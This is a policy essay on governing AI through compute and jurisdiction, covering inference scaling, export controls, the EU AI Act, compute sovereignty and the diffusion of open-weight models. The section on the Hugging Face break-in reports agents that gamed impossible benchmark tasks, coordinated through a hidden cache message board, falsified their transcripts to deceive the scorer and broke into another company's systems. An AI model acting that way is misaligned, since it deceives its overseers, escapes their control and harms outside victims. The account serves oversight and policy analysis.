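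That was in 2023, before reasoning models could make good use of longer runs. Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. Still, his example seems much more plausible for problems with checkable answers than for, say, legal advice, where the older estimates would suggest an equivalent nearer 10<sup>25</sup>. Unfortunately, breaking into a computer is often a checkable problem, since the attempt either works or fails.

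### From running compute to export controls

Lennart Heim, who formerly led research on compute at the policy institute RAND, applies similar reasoning to countries. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, when analysts thought of AI progress mainly in terms of training. ChinaTalk host Jordan Schneider suggested in *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that inference scaling makes the case for export controls "even stronger", and Heim agreed.

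He explained that if a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, it occupies its chips for ten times as long. A country short of chips might then serve one million users instead of ten million. Its companies would collect less revenue and data, so they could buy fewer chips for the next round of training.

The busy service in the table shows how large this effect could be. Suppose it gives its 100 billion answers in one year, or about 270 million a day. Somala says in *Ban the H20* that chips typically reach only about 10% of their top speed when they generate text. At that speed, the service would need about 64,000 H100s if each answer takes 1,000 tokens, and 6.4 million if each takes 100,000. Chinese companies have about a million H100-equivalents, which is easily enough to run the service at 1,000 tokens per answer but not at 100,000.

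This is why Heim expects export controls to affect an economy more than they affect any single model. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he compares chips to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make that product in large numbers or experiment much with new ones. He expected Chinese developers to match American models during 2025 and thought this would matter less than America's lead in total compute, which he put at roughly ten to one. If AI systems work like remote employees, a country with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many of them.

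RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), which Heim wrote with Ashley Lin, argues that the controls should therefore also cover chips suited to running models. How fast a chip runs a model depends heavily on how fast it can read its memory. Nvidia's H20, which the company could then sell to China, had far less computing speed than the H100 but faster memory. A rule based only on computing speed would miss much of the H20's value.

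Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview that this changes the purpose of the controls. When officials worried about training, they could name the kind of system they wanted to prevent. If they worry about whether a country can run a model for a million different purposes, the controls have more to do with the country's productivity. Heim replied that it depends, and that the official reasoning had evolved. But Miller's point is a serious one for anyone who supports the controls on safety grounds, because having a tenth of the compute reduces a country's medical research along with its cyberattacks and does little to stop a small team with one dangerous project.

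### The trained model as a ceiling

A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that the base model limits what anyone can achieve with more compute, since a weak model given a thousand times the compute may just repeat the same mistake. Goemans and colleagues discuss this objection and concede that many famous demonstrations, including Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher on tests at any given inference budget, and that the gains from extra inference eventually levelled off.

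Goemans and colleagues reply that models behind the frontier matter too. As widely available models become more capable, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the highest performance remains at the frontier. Suppose an attack requires the performance of a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and extra inference improves a model as much as ten times more training compute would. Any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would then be good enough, including some that are old or free to download. The leading developer could use the same techniques and stay just as far ahead, but that would not prevent the attack.

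This reply is convincing for harms with a fixed level of difficulty, such as making a known pathogen. It is weaker for contests, such as attacking and defending a computer network, where the side with the better model may keep its advantage. The objection doesn't weaken the case that compute matters overall, because a better base model usually takes more compute to train. But it does show that compute used to run a model can only partly replace compute used to train it, which is why Goemans and colleagues would add to the rules for models rather than replace them.

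### Why importance does not imply control

Even if compute matters more for capability, governments cannot necessarily do more by controlling it. Talent is important too, for example, but regulators cannot ration it. Compute is important if adding or removing chips makes a large difference to what an AI system can do, but to govern it, officials must also be able to find the chips, count them and deny them to particular people.

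The person with 100 hard questions needs 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP to answer them. Running at 10% of their top speed, 16 H100s could do this in about three and a half hours, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many without monitoring. The extra inference might make the difference between failure and success, but it is far too small for a regulator to notice.

People who agree that inference matters more still draw different conclusions about control. Schneider and Heim thought it strengthened the case for export controls. Somala warned that the export controls then in force restricted inference much less than training, partly because older chips remain useful for inference, though he too wanted stricter rules. Ord expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls all to become less effective, since more companies in more places can supply inference. Goemans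 and colleagues see major hurdles to monitoring inference in the cloud. Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern models while they run and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

This distinction weakens Heim's argument less than it weakens the argument about misuse. A country that wants AI agents throughout its economy needs millions of chips, which it cannot easily buy or hide. Someone who wants to carry out a single harmful task may need only a few chips for an afternoon.

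## The case for using jurisdiction over where models run

Advocates of governing AI where it runs pair compute with law because neither is enough alone. Officials who find the chips behind a dangerous use of AI still need the legal right to order a halt, demand records, send inspectors or sue. That right is of little use where it can't be enforced, as when a court bans an open-weight model that is already copied onto many private computers. A data centre, by contrast, has a known location, a named owner and an electricity contract, and jurisdiction determines which governments can give that owner orders.

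A regulator can approve a training run once, but authority over where a system runs has to last as long as the system does, because a company can change the system's tools, instructions or number of agents at any time.

### One service, five authorities

Suppose a Chinese-owned firm rents US-designed chips located in Malaysia from a Singapore company. It runs AI agents on them and sells access to customers in Europe. Investigators in Germany discover that one customer is using the agents to break into hospital networks. They want to stop the agents, identify the customer and get the logs.

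Malaysia can act most directly because the chips are on its territory. Its police can enter the building, copy what is on the servers and cut the power, and no other government can do this without its consent. But cutting the power would also interrupt the work of every other customer on the same machines. An inspector can't tell what the agents are doing by looking at the servers, and the firm may keep its customer records in another country. If the firm has a second copy of the weights, it can start again wherever it finds more chips. Malaysia may also hesitate to act, since it benefits from the data centre and the hospitals are in Germany.

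Authority over nationals gives the investigators a more precise option. Singapore can order its cloud company to suspend one customer and hand over the billing records, even though the machines are across the border. China can give orders to the parent of the firm that runs the agents. Both China and the United States have laws that require their companies to give data to the government, wherever they store it. However, a firm can rent through a new subsidiary or move to a provider from another country much faster than a state can change its laws. A company can also face conflicting demands if Singapore orders it to hand over records that Malaysian law forbids it to export.

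The United States can give orders only to the chip designer in this case, so its claim rests on the chips. It can deny them to the Singapore company unless that company turns away certain customers, which is roughly how the November 2026 rule on remote access works. The threat is most effective before delivery. Afterwards, the United States can fine the cloud company or deny it further chips, but American officials have no right to enter a Malaysian building and shut anything down. Export law is also badly suited to the crime in question. It mainly controls who gets the hardware, so it might block a harmless Chinese-owned translation service but fail to stop someone with a Canadian passport from hacking a hospital.

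Europe's claim rests on the firm selling there, which lets European authorities set conditions and keep the firm out if it refuses to meet them. This works on a company that wants European revenue but does much less about a service that people elsewhere use against Europe. If the firm stopped selling in Europe and the hacker moved to Brazil, Germany could still prosecute, because the damage occurred on German soil, but it would need other states to hand over the suspect and the evidence.

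So the investigators' best chance is probably a request to Singapore, with Malaysia as the fallback. Neither government has to agree.

### Europe's reach through its market

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed attempt to use a market in this way. Its scope clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers companies that sell AI systems or general-purpose models in the EU, wherever they are based. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign providers and users if somebody in the EU uses the system's output.

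The clause covers the hypothetical firm as a seller and its German business customers as users. Under the provision on output, the Act could also apply to a Swiss agency that ran the agents and sent the results to a client in Munich. The European Commission's *Recital 22* gives a related example of a European company contracting work to a foreign operator whose AI system would count as high-risk under the Act. Without such a provision, European companies could avoid the rules by outsourcing.

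This clause applies wherever the chips are. Europe can regulate the service from Malaysia without access to the Malaysian building, which is useful for a region that hosts little of the world's AI compute. But without that access, European officials can't physically stop the service at its source.

The EU began enforcing its AI Act on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Commission's AI Office can now request technical documents from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, demand corrections and impose fines. The Act's transparency rules, which took effect the same day, require companies to tell users when they are talking to a chatbot. A company that ignores these rules risks a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a large firm can't treat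 the fine as a small cost of its European business. The rules for high-risk systems, including outsourced ones, don't start until December 2027.

The AI Office first used its investigative powers in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. More than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data had to provide them and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. A second group, including developers of some of the most advanced models, received questions about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. These requests show the right to demand records being used, though requesting documents is a much weaker measure than ordering a halt.

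Foreign companies might follow European rules everywhere, because it can cost more to maintain a separate version of a product for one market. Lawyers call this the "Brussels effect". Slaughter and May's *EU AI Act Provider Briefing* (2026) discusses whether the Act will have this effect, but warns that many of the issues that matter most to providers are still unclear. Companies can't adopt the Act's rules worldwide until they know what those rules require.

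### Models that stay inside the company

Regulating what is sold in its market gives Europe no obvious authority over a model that nobody sells. This is a serious gap, because developers often use their most capable models themselves before releasing them. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Some companies already use unreleased models to help build the next ones.

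Pistillo considers it an open question whether the EU AI Act covers AI that developers use internally, but he thinks it often does. The Act applies to a provider that "puts into service" an AI system, which includes supplying the system for the provider's "own use in the Union". This would seem to cover an American developer that gives its Paris staff an in-house coding agent. The Paris staff could also count as users in the EU. Even if the agent ran only in the United States, the developer might come under the Act by sending the agent's research results to Paris for staff to use.

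It is harder to show that the Act covers models used in-house, because it applies to a general-purpose model only once the provider has "placed it on the market", which does not seem to describe internal use. Pistillo relies on recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. Under the recital, a model counts as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Since a model is of little use without tools and access, most internal models would qualify quickly.

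The best argument for the other side comes from the same recital, which exempts a model that a company uses only for internal processes, provided these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Separate articles exclude AI that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development, as well as testing before a system goes into use. A developer whose agents design its next model could classify all of that work as research.

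Pistillo answers that "sole purpose" is a narrow phrase that would not cover a general agent that also drafts contracts for the legal department. That seems right, but a developer could keep a separate model for research alone, and regulators would probably most want to see that model. The dispute then depends on whether commercial work on the next product counts as scientific research, and whether an agent that does that work is essential to the product. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the problem by explicitly requiring large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own frontier models.

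*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) connects the question to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later reported that a model it used only for internal research had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. An agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. From 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, because nobody could exploit the flaw.

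*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. The agents all installed software from the same internal store, where some noticed traces of the others and began leaving messages by creating folders in the store's cache. About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

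Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended flaw, so hundreds of agents divided up the work of deceiving it. One agent acted as coordinator and issued roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could have ruined their own chances, to get information for the group. Others found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained some of this falsification, all of it small in scale.

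The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. It began on 11 July and involved about 700 agents. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A test of a single agent would therefore have missed part of what the group could do, which supports the argument about system-level capability. The incident also supports the case for authority over whoever runs the model. One company controlled the agents and could have stopped them if it had known what they were doing. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

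On 16 November, California sued OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The suit does not rely on an AI-specific law or any measure of compute. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its unsafe testing endangered anybody with a computer on the internet. It also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

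IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that these were incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. California wants a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found 80 violations by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, perhaps by agent or by customer, but the state's other demands matter more. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI operates and make it give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

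Because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco, California could easily establish jurisdiction without knowing which building the agents ran in. When a developer's location is known, authority over the company can therefore matter more than authority over the place where its models run.

Getting information was much harder. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI by invitation and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. The California Attorney General used subpoenas and complains of receiving little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, but the investigators apparently learned more in six days than the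 state did from its first round of demands. METR now wants independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months. A legal right of access would make these investigations less dependent on a company's goodwill, but the state would have to enforce it quickly.

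California also cites an incident in June 2026, when OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites. Australia could claim authority because the harm occurred there. But the company, its staff and its records are in the United States, so Australian investigators would need American help, much as the German investigators need help from Singapore.

### What host countries control

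Countries that host data centres, or would like to, often discuss these questions in terms of "compute sovereignty". *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the idea into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of those that supply the chips. The paper applies this scheme to nine cloud providers that together have about 70% of the world market.

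In the hypothetical case, the three answers are Malaysia, Singapore and the United States. Malaysia appears sovereign when judged by where the data centres are, but much less so when judged by who owns them. The scheme leaves out the customer, who is Chinese in this case and decides what the chips are used for.

Many countries lack even the territorial level. ITPro reports a count in which 132 of 225 cloud regions (clusters of large data centres) had AI chips. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) repeats a division of the world into a "Compute North" that can develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mostly just run it, and a "Compute Desert" with no significant AI hardware. A country in the Compute Desert can regulate what companies sell to its citizens, but it has no machines to inspect or switch off. If jurisdiction over running models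 becomes the main way to govern AI, such countries will depend on host countries whose interests may differ from theirs.

Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act, which sets four tiers of European ownership and location and aims to keep foreign providers away from sensitive work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that a country can be sovereign in some parts of the technology and dependent in others, and that a country behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all offer a compromise in the form of "sovereign" products, which give a host country more control over its data and the computers it uses. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products often change how a country depends on foreign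 suppliers.

The Gulf states have made the largest bargains of this kind. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would operate the data centres. If 20,000 H100 chips draw 25 megawatts, as Sastry and colleagues estimate, five gigawatts could power about 4 million of them, not counting the power needed for cooling. That is several times as many as all Chinese companies own. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions.

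Of the three levels of jurisdiction, the Emirates gain the territorial one, while the United States keeps jurisdiction over the chips and, at least in part, the operators. Supporters see this as a way to extend American authority to machines that the Gulf states might otherwise have bought from China. Critics worry about putting so much hardware where another government controls physical access and electricity. American conditions are strongest while the host still wants the next shipment. If the host seized the buildings in a serious dispute, Washington could withhold new chips, repairs and software but could not easily recover the chips already there.

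### The charge of "long-arm jurisdiction"

China objects to much of this on principle. In February 2023 its foreign ministry published a paper accusing the United States of "long-arm jurisdiction", by which it means applying American law to foreign people and companies with only weak connections to America. On this view, a state with an important market or technology can impose its rules on people who had no say in making them.

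The complaint is easy to understand in the invented case, where a Singapore company dealing with a Chinese-owned customer in Malaysia may have to follow American rules because of the chips in the servers. In May 2025, US officials went further, warning that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export law, on the grounds that Huawei had probably made them with American technology. China's commerce ministry called this bullying and said anyone who helped enforce it might be breaking Chinese law. A cloud company could thus face punishment in one country for obeying the other's law.

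Defenders reply that China does the same. In October 2025 it announced export rules for rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics. The rules covered some foreign-made goods containing very small amounts of Chinese material, and China suspended them a month later. The comparison is a fair point about consistency, but it doesn't show that either country is justified, and it doesn't help Malaysia or Singapore.

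A better reply is that harm from AI also crosses borders. If AI agents running in one country can break into hospitals in another, a rule that only the host country may act leaves the victims unprotected when that country cannot or will not help. Companies can also avoid a market's conditions by not selling there. This second argument works well for the AI Act's rules on sales but less well for its provision on output, because a foreign provider may not know where its customers' results end up. It is weakest for controls that follow a chip through several owners, because the last owner may never have dealt with the United States. Agreements between states would remove most of the objection. The Gulf deals are closer to such agreements than the Huawei warning is, because the host countries accepted the conditions, though a country that badly wants chips has limited room to refuse.

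### Could developers move somewhere laxer?

Strict rules might simply drive developers away. Whether that works depends on what they move.

Running a finished model elsewhere is fairly easy, because the weights are a file and customers barely notice the distance. Ord adds that inference, unlike a big pre-training run, does not need one huge data centre, so a company can spread the work over smaller sites in several countries. A law that applied only where a model runs would therefore be easy to avoid, as long as the new location had enough chips. Most of the world lacks enough chips for a large service, though a small one could run in many more places.

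Moving the company is harder. California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90% of the American total, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A developer that left would have to persuade its researchers to follow, and it might also need permission. WTOP's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025) reports that California and Delaware both had oversight of OpenAI's plans to restructure, because the company operates from California and is incorporated in Delaware. When California's attorney general let a revised plan proceed in October 2025, he announced that OpenAI had committed to stay in the state. Most companies have made no such commitment, and few have the nonprofit obligations that gave officials this power. California's finances also depend heavily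 on the industry, since half of the $366 billion was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The state sued OpenAI anyway, but a poorer one might not have dared to.

Europe can still regulate sales in Europe, and the United States can still regulate American hardware, even if a developer moves its company or its chips. A developer that wants customers and the best chips will therefore remain subject to several governments.

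Relocation could work best for internal use. A developer could run its research agents in a permissive country, keep their output away from its European staff, and sell only the model the agents helped build. The AI Act would apply to the new model when it reached the market, but perhaps never to the agents. The host country could inspect the agents, and so could the developer's home state if it had a law like California's. If neither wanted to, the United States could still threaten to withhold chips, but it would first have to find out what the agents were doing.

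## The case that control over compute is weakening

Withholding chips from a developer works only if the developer needs a lot of them. Sceptics of compute governance think developers need fewer every year. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Anyone can download models that are months behind the best ones, and companies can run those models at many small sites instead of one large one.

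### What a fixed capability costs

Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that by 2019 developers could match the accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less computation. Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improve, would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient over the same period. Multiplied together, the two gains would have cut the cost of matching AlexNet by a factor of nearly 500.

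Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give a more recent estimate that covers many abilities at once. They took 1,324 test results from 179 models and used the overlaps between tests to place every model on a single scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit from extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training methods. Meta trained several sizes of its Llama models with the same methods, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute and gives an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. At that rate, ln *F* can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year without reducing capability. This divides the training compute needed by e<sup>1.77</sup>, or roughly six.

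The table starts with a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million. Scher and colleagues assume the threefold rate for their draft treaty. Ho and colleagues get the ninefold rate when they follow the most efficient models of each period instead of the most capable.

| Years later | FLOP needed, falling threefold a year | FLOP needed, falling sixfold a year | FLOP needed, falling ninefold a year | Rental cost at the sixfold rate |
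|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>26</sup> | $100 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $17 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $460,000 |

At the sixfold rate, a well-funded university lab can afford, after three years, a capability that only a few companies could afford at the start. If the number of operations a dollar buys also doubles every two years, the cost after three years is closer to $160,000. The training run would fall below 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the threshold for the ban in MIRI's draft treaty, after a little more than two and a half years.

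The rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues report a range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall in the compute needed each year. At the 50-fold rate, the $100 million model would cost $800 after three years. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*, which they could measure in only three families of Llama models. Two of the families imply that the compute needed falls four- or fivefold a year. The third implies a twentyfold fall, but Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of that result. The rate may also differ between small and large training runs. Still, at any of the three rates in the table, a fixed limit on training compute permits much more capable models after a few years than it did at first.

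Running a model is also getting cheaper. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* covers a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level performance fell from about $20 per million tokens in 2023 to about $0.40 in 2026, a 50-fold drop, or nearly fourfold a year.

### Models that anyone can download

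Nobody has to pay even the reduced training cost if somebody else publishes a good enough model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag for the best open-weight models at four months, a capability gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

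Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. One plausible reason is that developers can tune their models to questions they have seen, so the longer figure may be closer to the truth for unfamiliar work.

For hacking, the gap is also somewhat longer than the headline figures. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports this for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, using an index that Epoch AI published in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier version, GLM-5.2, in more detail. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a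 human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that the lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A short lag can still mean a large gap in ability when the leading models are improving fast. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

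Open-weight models also come with weaker restraints. AISI points out that their developers can't recall them, watch for misuse or ban users. Users can often remove the safety training, and some models seem to have little to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology tasks.

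### From a rack of chips to a home computer

Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Its weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, although most are stored in only four bits each, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses 64 or more AI chips. Even Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, calls this open but not runnable by most people who have the file.

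Smaller models need less hardware but perform less well. On the index Mozilla used, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the leading model, and the best that fits on a single GPU scored 23 points below it. The three- and four-month figures therefore apply to people who can rent a large server or pay somebody else to run the model, not to somebody with a gaming computer.

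That person doesn't have to wait long, though. Developers can shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely, or by training a small model to imitate a large one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer GPUs matched the best models from at most a year earlier. Owners can also make up for a model's small size by running it for longer. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen that performed as well as OpenAI's o3-mini once researchers applied a new technique for using extra compute when running the model.

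The main proposals for governing chips exclude consumer hardware, so they do not cover capabilities that can run on home computers. Extending them to home computers would mean monitoring millions of ordinary people.

### Running a model in many places

Ord expects data centre monitoring, customer checks and export controls to weaken because companies can spread inference over many smaller sites. Governments then learn less by watching the largest data centres.

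Suppose a company divides 20,000 H100s among 200 sites, with 100 chips at each. A single site with all the chips would draw about 25 megawatts. Each of the 200 sites draws 125 kilowatts, only slightly more than a standard Nvidia rack. The sites would be poorly suited to training a large model, but each probably has enough chips to run one as big as Kimi K3.

Spreading compute across more providers also makes customer checks easier to evade, because a customer needs only one provider to accept it. Suppose each provider catches a disguised customer nine times out of ten, and the providers don't tell each other about the customers they refuse. A disguised customer that tries three providers has a 27% chance of being accepted by at least one, and that chance rises to 96% if it tries 30.

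Open-weight models increase the number of suppliers. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* explains that almost any cloud provider can sell access to one. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside provider charged $0.18. A user banned from DeepSeek's own service could therefore go elsewhere and pay less. The same article suggests that American limits on chip sales helped push Chinese developers towards models that run efficiently, which would make the limits less effective at holding them back.

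The growing share of AI chips owned by five large American companies, including Microsoft, counts against Ord's argument. A rule that binds Microsoft applies to its small sites as well as its large ones. Spreading chips across many sites therefore weakens inspections of particular buildings more than it weakens rules for big cloud companies. Even those rules would miss a customer who needs only a few dozen chips and can rent them from a small provider.

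### Why the biggest spenders can stay ahead

Cheaper training also helps the companies that already have the most compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given capability costs less over time, so more people can train a model with it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget, including the largest, produces a better model over time.

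A hypothetical example shows both effects. A leading developer spends $100 million on each new model, a mid-sized company $3 million and a research group $100,000. Efficiency improves sixfold a year. At today's efficiency, training a model with Capability X costs $100 million, and training one with the more advanced Capability Y costs $3 billion. The table shows how much spending at today's efficiency each budget is equivalent to, and which capabilities it can reach.

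| Developer | Now | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, $100 million | $100 million: X | $3.6 billion: X and Y | $130 billion: X and Y |
| Company, $3 million | $3 million: neither | $108 million: X | $3.9 billion: X and Y |
| Research group, $100,000 | $100,000: neither | $3.6 million: neither | $130 million: X |

The access effect spreads capability X from the leader to the company and the research group over four years. The performance effect means the leader has reached capability Y by the time the company reaches X. The leader's budget is 1,000 times the research group's throughout. By the time the group can train a model with X, the leader has probably gone beyond Y.

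The example assumes, as Pilz and colleagues do, that budgets stay constant, that everyone gets the same efficiency improvements and that developers use only the models they train. In practice, the largest companies have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which would lengthen their lead. Publishing weights shortens the lead. If the company in the example releases its model in the second year, the research group gets X immediately instead of waiting two more years.

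Real leads seem shorter than this reasoning suggests. At sixfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about 15 months behind. If every budget also tripled each year, the lag would shrink to just under ten months. That lag is consistent with the results on private benchmarks, but not with a lag of three or four months. The developers of the best open-weight models may have much more than a tenth of the leaders' budgets, or they may learn a lot from the leaders' published research and from the models themselves. *Interconnects*, a newsletter about AI research, doubts that copying explains much, and its piece on Kimi K3 credits Moonshot with competing against Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources". If that is right, a large advantage in compute gives a company only a fairly brief lead.

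The order of events in 2026 still fits the performance effect. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and open-weight models followed. Interconnects describes open models as in "a state of perpetual catch-up" because the best closed ones keep making new tasks possible.

A lead in compute loses its value where better performance stops being useful, a point that Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Classifiers could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so the company with the most compute has little left to gain on that task, and others can catch up. But in financial trading or a court case, even a slight advantage over an opponent remains useful. Attacks with a fixed level of difficulty are more like reading digits, because others can catch up to the level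 required. The leader's better model then helps the victims only if someone uses it to protect them.

### Using the lead to prepare

If the sceptics are right, controls on compute can delay a dangerous capability but can't keep it scarce. A government that relied on them would have to keep lowering its thresholds and would end up regulating universities and small companies. The alternative, often called societal resilience, is to assume that the capability will spread and make society better able to cope. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) took this view in a June 2026 warning. On his reading, they have concluded that nobody can now reserve AI's offensive hacking abilities for well-meaning users, so organisations have to prepare.

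Pilz and colleagues also want governments to prepare, but they see more use for compute controls in the meantime. Since the largest spenders will usually reach a dangerous capability first, governments can focus their scrutiny on a few companies and the biggest clusters. They can require those companies to test for dangerous abilities and share the results, which gives others time to prepare. Publishing a leading model's weights would immediately end that preparation time, so Pilz and colleagues want developers to share them only with responsible researchers.

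Some of the preparation does not involve AI. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments can control laboratory equipment, so that knowing how to make a pathogen is not enough to make one. Other defences use the leader's own models, which can, for instance, look for flaws in software before attackers have models that can do the same.

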